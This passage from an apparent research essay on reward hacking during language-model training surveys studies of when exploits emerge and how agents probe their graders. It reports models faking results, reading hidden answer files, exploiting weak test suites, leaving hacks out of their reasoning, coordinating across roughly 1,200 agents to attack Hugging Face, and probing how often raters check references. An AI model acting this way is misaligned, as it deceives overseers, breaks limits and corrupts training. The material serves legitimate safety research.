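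The GPT-OSS models are reasoning models, and the researchers had trained them on documents about the tricks. Asked general questions about reward hacking, the document-trained models mentioned one of the three tricks 25–30% of the time, compared with 0–7% for models that had not read the documents. But before reinforcement learning, they hacked very rarely unless the prompt encouraged it. The researchers had to encourage exploration to get any hacking in this version, partly by sampling more rollouts per prompt. The comparison with the Olmo models is confounded because only the GPT-OSS models had already been through OpenAI's full post-training.

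### Training with and without reasoning

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, ran what seems to be the closest published comparison of onset with and without reasoning. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on about 6,000 responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash, keeping a simulated chain of thought before each response for one copy and removing it for the other. They then trained both copies with GRPO against the same reward model and added a bonus of half a standard deviation of reward to any response that contained the word "absolutely".

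| Training step | Rollouts with "absolutely", without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

Bhaskar and colleagues did not define an onset threshold. If we set it at half of all rollouts, the model with reasoning reached it between steps 40 and 70, and the model without reasoning between steps 70 and 100. Both shares rose steeply after passing 15–19%, so the curves look the same except for a shift of about 30 steps. The reasoning model led even though it used the word less often at the start, which would have made it about three times slower under the plain growth equation.

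The experiment does not measure how planning affects the search for a rare exploit. Each step had about 512 rollouts, so even at a 1% share, about five rollouts in the first step contained the word. Both models therefore had rewarded examples from the beginning, and the difference came from how quickly training amplified them. This may be because a plan to write emphatically makes the word more likely on many prompts at once, but the shares alone can't confirm that.

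Another reason for caution is that the two copies were fine-tuned on different data, so they did not start as the same policy. The comparison also appears to be based on one run of each, and *SimHack* found large differences in onset between runs of the same recipe. Finally, a bonus for a harmless word gives a model no reason to decide against using it.

Bhaskar and colleagues also compared the models before and after reinforcement learning to look for habits that the reward model might have encouraged without any planted bonus.

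| Habit | Change without reasoning | Change with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | +166 words | +170 words |
| Bullet points per response | +6.8 | +3.1 |
| Responses that praise themselves | +11.4 points | +21.7 points |
| Responses that end by inviting more conversation | +17.6 points | +23.2 points |

Reasoning was associated with more self-praise, more invitations to continue, and fewer bullet points, but no real difference in length. These are changes over a whole run, so they don't show which model picked up a habit first.

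A gridworld experiment in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) is closer to the problem of finding a rare first reward, although it does not involve exploits. The reward was so sparse that agents without pretraining could not learn the task. The fastest learners were pretrained agents that could output "thought" symbols, which triggered skills from their pretraining. Pretraining also helped agents without the symbols, because certain sequences of ordinary moves triggered the same skills, but these sequences were harder to discover than a single symbol. Similarly, thinking about the grader could help a language model find an exploit sooner if it already has the skill to write it.

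Other studies compare models that are no longer in training. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on data that included a small share of hacks. Prompting them to reason strengthened the internal signals associated with hacking in some Llama and Falcon models, but the effect was weaker or negative in Qwen models. Models with extensive reasoning training also have higher exploit rates in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, but their training differs in other ways.

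No published experiment seems to start from the same policy and compare how soon training brings out a truly rare exploit with and without reasoning. Qwen3 models would suit such an experiment because they can answer with or without a chain of thought. Researchers would need to measure how often the model produces the exploit in each mode before training. Otherwise, if the exploit took hold sooner in one mode, they couldn't tell whether the first reward came earlier or reinforcement was faster afterwards.

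### Recognizing exploits before using them often

If planning drives hacking, a policy should start reasoning about its grader before it hacks. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tested whether the reasoning comes first during training. They call the abilities they measured PRIME, which is unrelated to Prime Intellect.

Their main policy was Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, which they trained with GRPO on competitive programming problems. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete suite with the same three weaknesses that the Meta and Duke group used. The prompt asked for a chain of thought but did not mention the weaknesses. A rollout counted as a hack if it scored at least 80% on this suite and less than 10% on a complete one.

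Throughout training, the researchers showed the policy the same problems with ready-made solutions, some of which were hacks. They asked the policy whether each solution was correct, whether a limited test suite would accept it, and whether there was some way it could pass despite failing the task. Two language models scored the replies from 0 to 5.

| Measure | Threshold | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a solution is correct | 0.25 | about 27 |
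| Predicting whether a limited test suite accepts it | 0.25 | about 47 |
| Explaining how an exploit would pass | 0.25 | about 103 |
| Hacking | 25% of rollouts at two consecutive evaluations | about 164 |

The policy could explain exploits about 60 steps before hacking became sustained. However, hacking counted as sustained only once a quarter of rollouts were hacks, so individual hacks could occur earlier. In an example from Beigi and colleagues, the policy was already using one of the three tricks at step 40, returning an object that counts as equal to anything, and treated this as a correct solution. At step 80 it was unsure. By step 140 it wrote that the code did not solve the problem but that the tests would accept it.

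That example instead suggests that the policy first produced the exploit by mistake, was rewarded for it by the evaluator, and only later learned to describe it as an exploit. The totals also support this order. When the policy assessed a fixed set of hacks, it treated them as correct solutions in its reasoning in 82% of cases at step 40 and in 14% at step 200. The thresholds therefore show that the policy could recognize exploits before it hacked often, but not that it recognized them before its first rewarded hack.

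The questions also supply much of the reasoning that planning would have to produce, because each one describes a finished exploit and asks whether it could pass without solving the problem. A policy that answers well may still never generate that question itself while writing code.

#### Whether recognition causes hacking

Beigi and colleagues combined the three measures into one score, the share of ready-made hacks for which the policy did well on all three. The score predicted future hacking better than the current hacking rate alone. Checkpoints with a hacking rate below 5% but a high score reached an average rate of 37% within 20 steps. Checkpoints already at 15–30% but with a low score averaged 25% after the same interval.

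This could make the score a useful warning. The score is weaker as evidence of cause, because the comparison controls for the hacking rate but not for the stage of training. A checkpoint with a high score has usually had more training, and other changes during that time could have brought it close to the steep part of the curve.

In another experiment, the researchers copied the policy at about step 180 and changed its reward without telling it. When they blocked two of the three exploits, the policy switched to the third. Its ability to explain that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of the exploit did. When they rewarded only real success, the hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%, while the recognition score barely changed. A policy can therefore still recognize exploits after it has mostly stopped using them.

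When the researchers brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. They think the retained ability helped the policy return to hacking. The hacks that remained could also explain the faster return. In the two-option growth model, an exploit that starts at 3% reaches 25% about seven times faster than one that starts at 0.4%, without any recognition. The policy's actual hacking rate at the start of training may not have been 0.4%, but the rebound alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

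The best causal evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers removed directions in the policy's activations that corresponded to the three abilities. Hacking fell by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy in a setting without the evaluator fell only from 61% to 59%. Removing the directions also reduced honest solutions that passed the incomplete tests but only partly satisfied the complete ones, and ordinary failures became more common. So these representations seem to contribute to hacking once training has developed them. Since the directions came from step 200, the result does not show that the policy needed them to find its first exploit.

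In the same study, a higher recognition score did not always go with more hacking. Among the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest recognition score, 0.82, but hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models, at 48%. Beigi and colleagues suggest that its safety training partly held back the hacking. Such training would lower $a$, the chance of acting on a thought about the grader, without lowering $c$.

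### Accidental and deliberate exploits

In April 2026, EleutherAI published a study that tried to estimate the probability of exploits too rare to appear in ordinary samples. The researchers assumed that a reasoning model would usually reason about how to exploit the problem before producing a rare exploit. Their estimates failed, which was evidence against that assumption.

#### Estimating a rare probability

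The method is called importance sampling. Instead of waiting for the policy to write a rare thought, researchers take thoughts from another source, let the policy continue from them, and correct for how unlikely the policy was to write them itself. If $q$ is the distribution of the borrowed openings $z$, the exploit's probability is

$$P(\text{exploit}\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\left[\frac{\pi(z\mid x)}{q(z\mid x)}\,P(\text{exploit}\mid x,z)\right].$$

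This is the same sum over chains, written as an average over openings drawn from another source. Suppose the policy produces a certain opening once in 10,000 chains and exploits the problem 20% of the time after it. The opening contributes 1 in 50,000 to the exploit's probability, so ordinary sampling would need an average of 50,000 rollouts to produce one exploit that starts this way. If the opening makes up 10% of the other source's samples, researchers need about 50 samples. They weight each exploit by $0.0001/0.1 = 0.001$, so the estimate is still 1 in 50,000.

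The method works only if the borrowed openings resemble what the policy would write. EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of GPT-OSS 20B, called the donor, on exploitative solutions that contained no reasoning, then had it reason before answering. Because the fine-tuning did not train its reasoning directly, the donor's reasoning still read like the original model's, but about 34% of its reasoning chains ended in a successful exploit.

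At the first checkpoint, the policy exploited the problem 18.6% of the time after the donor's first 100 words, compared with 0.9% after a 100-word opening written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The policy also assigned far higher probability to the donor's openings.

#### Where the estimates failed

EleutherAI compared its estimates with the exploit rates it measured by sampling the model normally.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
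|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |

The estimate was about 60 times too low at checkpoint 6 and about 100,000 times too low at checkpoints 1 and 15. Most of the estimates were determined by a few exploits with very uneven weights, which also explains how a later estimate could exceed 100%. In theory the method is correct on average, but if the borrowed openings don't include the policy's most likely route to an exploit, almost every estimate will be too low.

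EleutherAI searched the reasoning before ordinary exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". The reasoning contained no such words for three of the four exploits at checkpoint 6, 62.5% of the 56 at checkpoint 15, and 16.7% of the 192 at checkpoint 44. Most early exploits followed ordinary reasoning that happened to end in exploitative code, and EleutherAI calls them "accidental". The borrowed openings began with talk of exploits, so they missed most of these early exploits.

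Four exploits are too few to establish a share, but the fall from 62.5% to 16.7% is too large to be due to chance. If these samples are typical, multiplying the shares by the measured exploit rates gives a rough rate for each route.

| Checkpoint | Exploits without such words, as a share of all outputs | Exploits with such words |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.28% | 0.17% |
| 44 | 1.1% | 5.5% |

Between the two checkpoints, accidental exploits became about four times more common and deliberate ones about 33 times. Planning contributed little to the earliest exploits but accounted for most of the later growth. This agrees with the example from Beigi and colleagues, in which the policy used an exploit before it could identify it as one.

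#### What the word counts can show about reinforcement learning

EleutherAI trained the model by supervised fine-tuning on examples of exploits because this was cheaper, gave a more predictable learning curve and avoided technical problems with its reinforcement learning software. Fine-tuning pushes a model toward exploits whether or not it has produced any itself. In reinforcement learning, accidental exploits would first have to earn rewards. Training might then reinforce ordinary reasoning followed by an exploit, so the shift to deliberate exploits could be slower or might not happen.

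The problems may also have made accidental exploits unusually common, because each prompt contained a disguised hint about the flaw, as in the group's earlier testbed. A model that mistook the hint for a normal requirement could exploit the checker while trying to follow instructions. The wording of a prompt can also affect deliberate exploitation, since EleutherAI had earlier found that how often a model uses exploits can depend heavily on whether the prompt asks for them.

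Complicated exploits are less likely to arise by accident. Four types in the study first appeared in ordinary samples at checkpoint 25 or later, and they were generally more complicated than the earlier ones. One requires the program to install a monitoring hook and read the expected answer while the checker is running. For these four types, the estimate at checkpoint 25 was 0.08%, close to the measured 0.10%. This agreement is only weak evidence that planning is the usual route to such exploits, because the estimates were improving for all types by that stage.

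The estimates were more useful for following a trend. Their slope over the first checkpoints perfectly separated the cases in which an exploit later passed 10% from those in which it didn't. The probability of example exploits written directly after the prompt, with no reasoning, predicted this no better than chance. That suggests the change appeared in the model's reasoning before it appeared in its direct answers. But the test had only 16 cases, and most of the negative ones came from models that had never trained on exploits, which made the prediction much easier than it would be in a real run.

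### Exploits that the reasoning leaves out

An exploit can be deliberate even if the chain of thought before it contains no exploit-related words. The policy may describe the exploit in other words, or its reasoning may not describe what determines the answer. The share of exploits that EleutherAI's search counted as accidental is therefore an upper limit on the true share. Beigi and colleagues found that their policy's chains of thought omitted nearly a third of the exploit mechanisms it could explain when asked.

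Golechha and colleagues saw policies reason about solving the problem honestly and then submit a hack, even though the prompt told them to make their reasoning faithful to their output. This was more common with a KL penalty of 0.02 than with none. For Olmo-7B, the two settings led to similar hacking rates. The pattern comes from only a few runs, and the researchers don't claim to have established its cause. One possible reason is that the penalty adds up over tokens. A chain of thought is often much longer than the few lines of code needed to exploit a test, so changing the reasoning would add more to the penalty than changing the answer.

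Planning does little to help a policy in this state. Generating the chain of thought still takes time, but the exploit no longer depends on it, so training is less likely to strengthen thoughts about the grader that could lead to other exploits. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model that hacks without mentioning the hack may have memorized a particular trick.

Exploits that take more working out are also more likely to appear in the reasoning. In the mathematics experiment from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, where more complex hints slowed learning, the hints gave away the answer either directly or through one to three further steps. The policy had to write out the more complex calculations, so a larger Qwen model that read its chains of thought could detect the cheating. The same monitor often missed cheating with the direct hint, and also missed exploits of a flawed reward model.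 Inventing a reference takes no calculation, so a policy could learn to do it without mentioning the rater in its chain of thought.

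## What changes when a model can investigate its evaluator during a task

An agent, meaning a model that works through a task over many turns with tools such as a command line, can investigate the evaluator during the task, while a model that only plans before it answers has to infer the evaluator's blind spots from what it already knows. If the agent's program fails the tests, it can open the test file, notice that the tests cover only three inputs, write code that handles those three and run the tests again. It can do this without earlier information about the evaluator and without any change to its parameters.

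### Search within an episode

An episode is one attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final submission, and counts as one rollout in training. To exploit its evaluator, an agent has to look for information about it, find a blind spot and then use it. If $l$ is the chance that it looks, $d$ the chance that looking reveals a blind spot and $u$ the chance that it uses what it found, the exploit's propensity is

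$$p = l\,d\,u.$$

Suppose an agent examines its evaluator in 1% of episodes, finds a flaw in 40% of those, and exploits the flaw half the time. It then attempts an exploit in 0.2% of episodes. With 256 episodes per step and an evaluator that accepts 60% of exploits, the first rewarded exploit occurs after about three steps on average. If a policy instead wrote the exploit by chance once in a million answers, this would take about 6,500 steps.

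An agent that can investigate its evaluator can have a high chance of finding a flaw because it doesn't have to guess. Suppose an agent can think of 1,000 tricks, one of which works. It has a 0.1% chance of finding that trick with one blind attempt, and a 2% chance with 20 attempts if it learns whether each one passed or failed. Reading the evaluator's code might reveal the right trick immediately.

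Retries also let an agent attempt an exploit without losing reward if it fails. In Steinhardt's example, deception scored higher on average than honesty only if it succeeded more than 91% of the time. If an agent can test the deception first and submit the honest answer when the test fails, it scores 6.5 when the deception works and 6 otherwise. Its average is $6.5p + 6(1-p)$, where $p$ is now the chance that the deception works, and this is above 6 for any $p$ greater than zero. The agent can also assemble an elaborate exploit piece by piece in one episode, even if only the finished version earns reward. But retrying helps in these ways only if the agent sees a verdict before it commits to an answer and nobody penalizes the failed attempt.

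### How a discovery carries over into training

Whatever the agent discovers during an episode stays in its context, the text it can currently see. Unless the developer has given the agent a lasting memory, the discovery is lost when the episode ends, and the next copy has to start again.

Training can make a model more likely to discover the next exploit. When an exploit is rewarded, training reinforces the steps that led to it, such as opening the test file, just as it reinforces the chain of thought before a rewarded answer. Those steps are useful against many evaluators, even when their flaws differ.

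Long episodes use more computation, which offsets some of the advantage of being able to search. If an agent's episode takes 100 times as much computation as a short answer, the same compute budget allows a hundredth as many episodes, and the wait grows from three steps to about 325. That is still a twentieth of the wait for the one-in-a-million exploit.

An agent could also be so good at finding a flaw that training doesn't make it any better. If every rollout in a group passes by using the exploit, GRPO leaves the policy unchanged. The policy would hack from the first step, and a study that defines onset by a threshold would record an onset of zero.

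### Ten games of Wordle

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* reports an experiment on search within a context, with fixed model parameters. The researchers had models play Wordle, a game of guessing a five-letter word from feedback on earlier guesses, and hid the answer in a file in a simulated file system that the models could access. Their software recorded a hack whenever a model read that file. Each model played 20 trajectories of ten consecutive games, with a memory of all previous games in the trajectory. Onset here is the first game with a hack, so it measures experience within a trajectory, not training steps.

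GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all hacked, but often only after several games. Once a model had hacked, it almost always hacked again in later games of the same trajectory. The researchers call this "addictive", but memory could explain much of it. After the first hack, the model has a record of where it found the answer and no longer needs to search. In one trace, Gemini noted that it had used a decrypted file in the previous game and was checking whether that would work again. The models may also have been more inclined to hack from the start in the trajectories where they hacked.

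The models had little to lose by searching. They were told in the prompt that file operations did not count as game turns, whereas every wrong guess used up one of a limited number of attempts. An agent with a tight time limit might search less.

The other two models, Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, never hacked in this setting. In another experiment, the researchers varied how hard the answer was to find, from a file whose location was in the prompt to an encrypted file in a crowded set of folders, and ran 30 trajectories per model at each of six levels. When the prompt gave the location, Qwen and Kimi read the file every time. At every other level they never read it, even when they only had to list the contents of their current folder. The reason they never hacked seems to be that they didn't look for the answer, although they may also have taken being given the location as permission to open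 the file.

A model with a true hack rate of almost 10% could still produce no hacks in 30 trajectories. Even at a rate of 1%, a training batch of 256 episodes would contain about two or three hacks. Both models also hacked in other parts of the benchmark. When the flaw was a bug in a game's source code, Qwen exploited it in 50% of trajectories and Kimi in 40%. In two-player games, each model read a file containing its opponent's private instructions in about 30% of trajectories.

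### Agents that read the checker

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* covers more ordinary work, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Kunvar Thaman, an independent researcher, gave 13 models a command line and a folder of task files. A run counts as an exploit if the logs show any of six kinds of shortcut, including reading the grader's private data, altering the scoring code and faking the output of a skipped step.

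In one task, the agent had to train a machine-learning model and report how well it performed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions, found that the script never loaded the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with plausible invented results. In another task, OpenAI's o3 listed the contents of its folder, found an index of answers that the instructions had not mentioned, and copied the answers. That took two tool calls, compared with about eight for an honest solution.

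R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate in the benchmark, 13.9% (95% interval 10.0% to 18.5%). DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining, had a rate of 0.6% (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%). The gap was similar in all four task families.

The comparison does not show that R1-Zero's higher exploit rate comes from planning in a chain of thought before acting, because the two models also differ in everything DeepSeek did after pretraining. V3 went mainly through supervised fine-tuning, while R1-Zero went through reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model. The reinforcement learning may have rewarded shortcuts past automatic checkers, which would raise the exploit rate even if planning had no effect. V3's fine-tuning may also have taught it to do tasks the way users intend. Thaman therefore describes the comparison as observational and does not claim that it isolates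 even the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the rest of the training.

The benchmark contains better evidence about access to the evaluator, because Thaman tested the same models in a hardened environment that restricted the files they could read, protected the grading code, verified each step and randomized intermediate outputs. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Restricting file access alone reduced exploits by a relative 36.9%. With the answer index gone, the agent from the log task solved that task honestly.

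However, hiding the grading criteria may encourage agents to fake their work. When Thaman linked tasks into chains, exploit rates rose sharply at a length of five. The fifth task is the first whose result depends on data the agent cannot see, so the agent can no longer check its own work. Thaman suggests that this makes agents more likely to take shortcuts. The evidence is limited, since each model attempted only five chains of each length and longer chains offer more opportunities for a shortcut. If he is right, an agent without access to the evaluator would find fewer real flaws in it but might more often submit faked work without knowing whether it will pass.

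### Deliberate search in frontier models

In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup (METR, 2026). METR counts it as cheating when a model scores better by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or by using strategies that the task forbids. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

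| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not reported |

METR considers none of these figures robust. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports that AI R&D-relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure.

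In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to get information about a hidden test suite. A model limited to one submission would have had to guess what the tests contained. METR also notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

The next month, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many of the agents were working on tasks that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible.

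The investigators judged that the agents attacked mainly to understand how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. According to a summary by Greenblatt, the agents had a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had arrived at their answers. An agent can therefore investigate its evaluator at length and still be wrong about it.

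Communication also lets many agents use a flaw that only one of them found. Suppose 1,200 agents each have a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a flaw on their own. On average, about one of them will find it, and there is a 70% chance that at least one does. If the agents share what they learn, all 1,200 can then use the flaw. In training, this could raise the number of exploits from almost none to hundreds within a single step.

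Both cases are good evidence that current agents search for blind spots deliberately. They don't show when in training the agents learned to do this, because they come from evaluations, which do not update the policy. An agent that started investigating its graders early in training could behave the same as one that started near the end. Earlier incidents from training were outside the scope of Wijk and colleagues' investigation. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR wants future investigations to establish whether such behaviour comes from particular reinforcement learning runs and whether it emerged suddenly. A developer could find out by saving copies of the model at different stages of training, running them on the same tasks, and recording when agents first examine their grader and when they first exploit it.

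### When agents leave an exploit alone

An agent can also find a flaw and decide not to use it. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates finding from using by planting clues that lead to forbidden material, such as another person's answers. An agent that comes across a clue is counted as cheating only if it tries to use the material. Across ten categories of task, average cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. The paper also reports that earlier models cheated less even when they found an opportunity, so better searching alone does not explain the newer models' higher rates.

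In one of their examples, the decision changed during an episode. Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein, and a log file revealed where a colleague's designs were. It first tried its own designs. After seven unsuccessful checks, it searched for the colleague's file, wrote that it should not look at the file, and opened it in its next action.

Being able to investigate an evaluator does not by itself make a model exploit it, and some models exploit their evaluators much less often than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 used no exploits on the standard tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, although both had the same tools and files as R1-Zero. More recent tests by the AI security company Gray Swan found reward hacking rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

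A low rate in one setting, however, is weak evidence of a low rate in another. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1% in Gray Swan's tests, but it cheated 62% of the time on CheatBench's mathematics tasks, where agents have to prove an open conjecture. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score means only that the agent did not take the opportunities they had planted. Even a 4.1% rate would produce about ten exploits in a batch of 256 episodes. If the evaluator accepted most of them, there would be plenty of rewarded exploits for reinforcement learning to reinforce.

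### Evaluators without files

A test suite is easy to investigate because its code determines exactly what it accepts. An LLM judge is harder to investigate, even if the agent can read its instructions. In CheatBench's drawing competition, the forbidden material was the judge's scoring rubric. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra never cheated in this category, while Claude Fable 5.1 did so 90% of the time and Grok 4.7 every time. A rubric describes what the judge should reward, but not where the judge makes mistakes. For example, an instruction to reward accurate references doesn't show whether the judge will open them.

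A human rater's habits are usually not written down, so an agent can only infer them from the rater's reactions. Under Steinhardt's scores, inventing a reference raises the agent's expected score if the rater checks one reference in 20, but not if the rater checks one in five. An agent would need to have 14 invented references accepted in a row to rule out, with 95% confidence, a rater who checks one in five, and 59 to rule out one who checks one in 20. A rater usually gives one verdict per answer, after the agent has submitted it, so an agent can rarely collect this much evidence in an episode. The evidence would have to accumulate over training, where human ratings are scarce.

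Conversation gives an agent more information about its evaluator, because the agent can make a small false claim, see whether the person objects, and adjust what it says next. An agent with access to a company's files might also find rating guidelines or records of past ratings. If those records showed that raters had never marked down a response for an invented reference, the agent could learn about this blind spot almost as quickly as by reading a flawed test.
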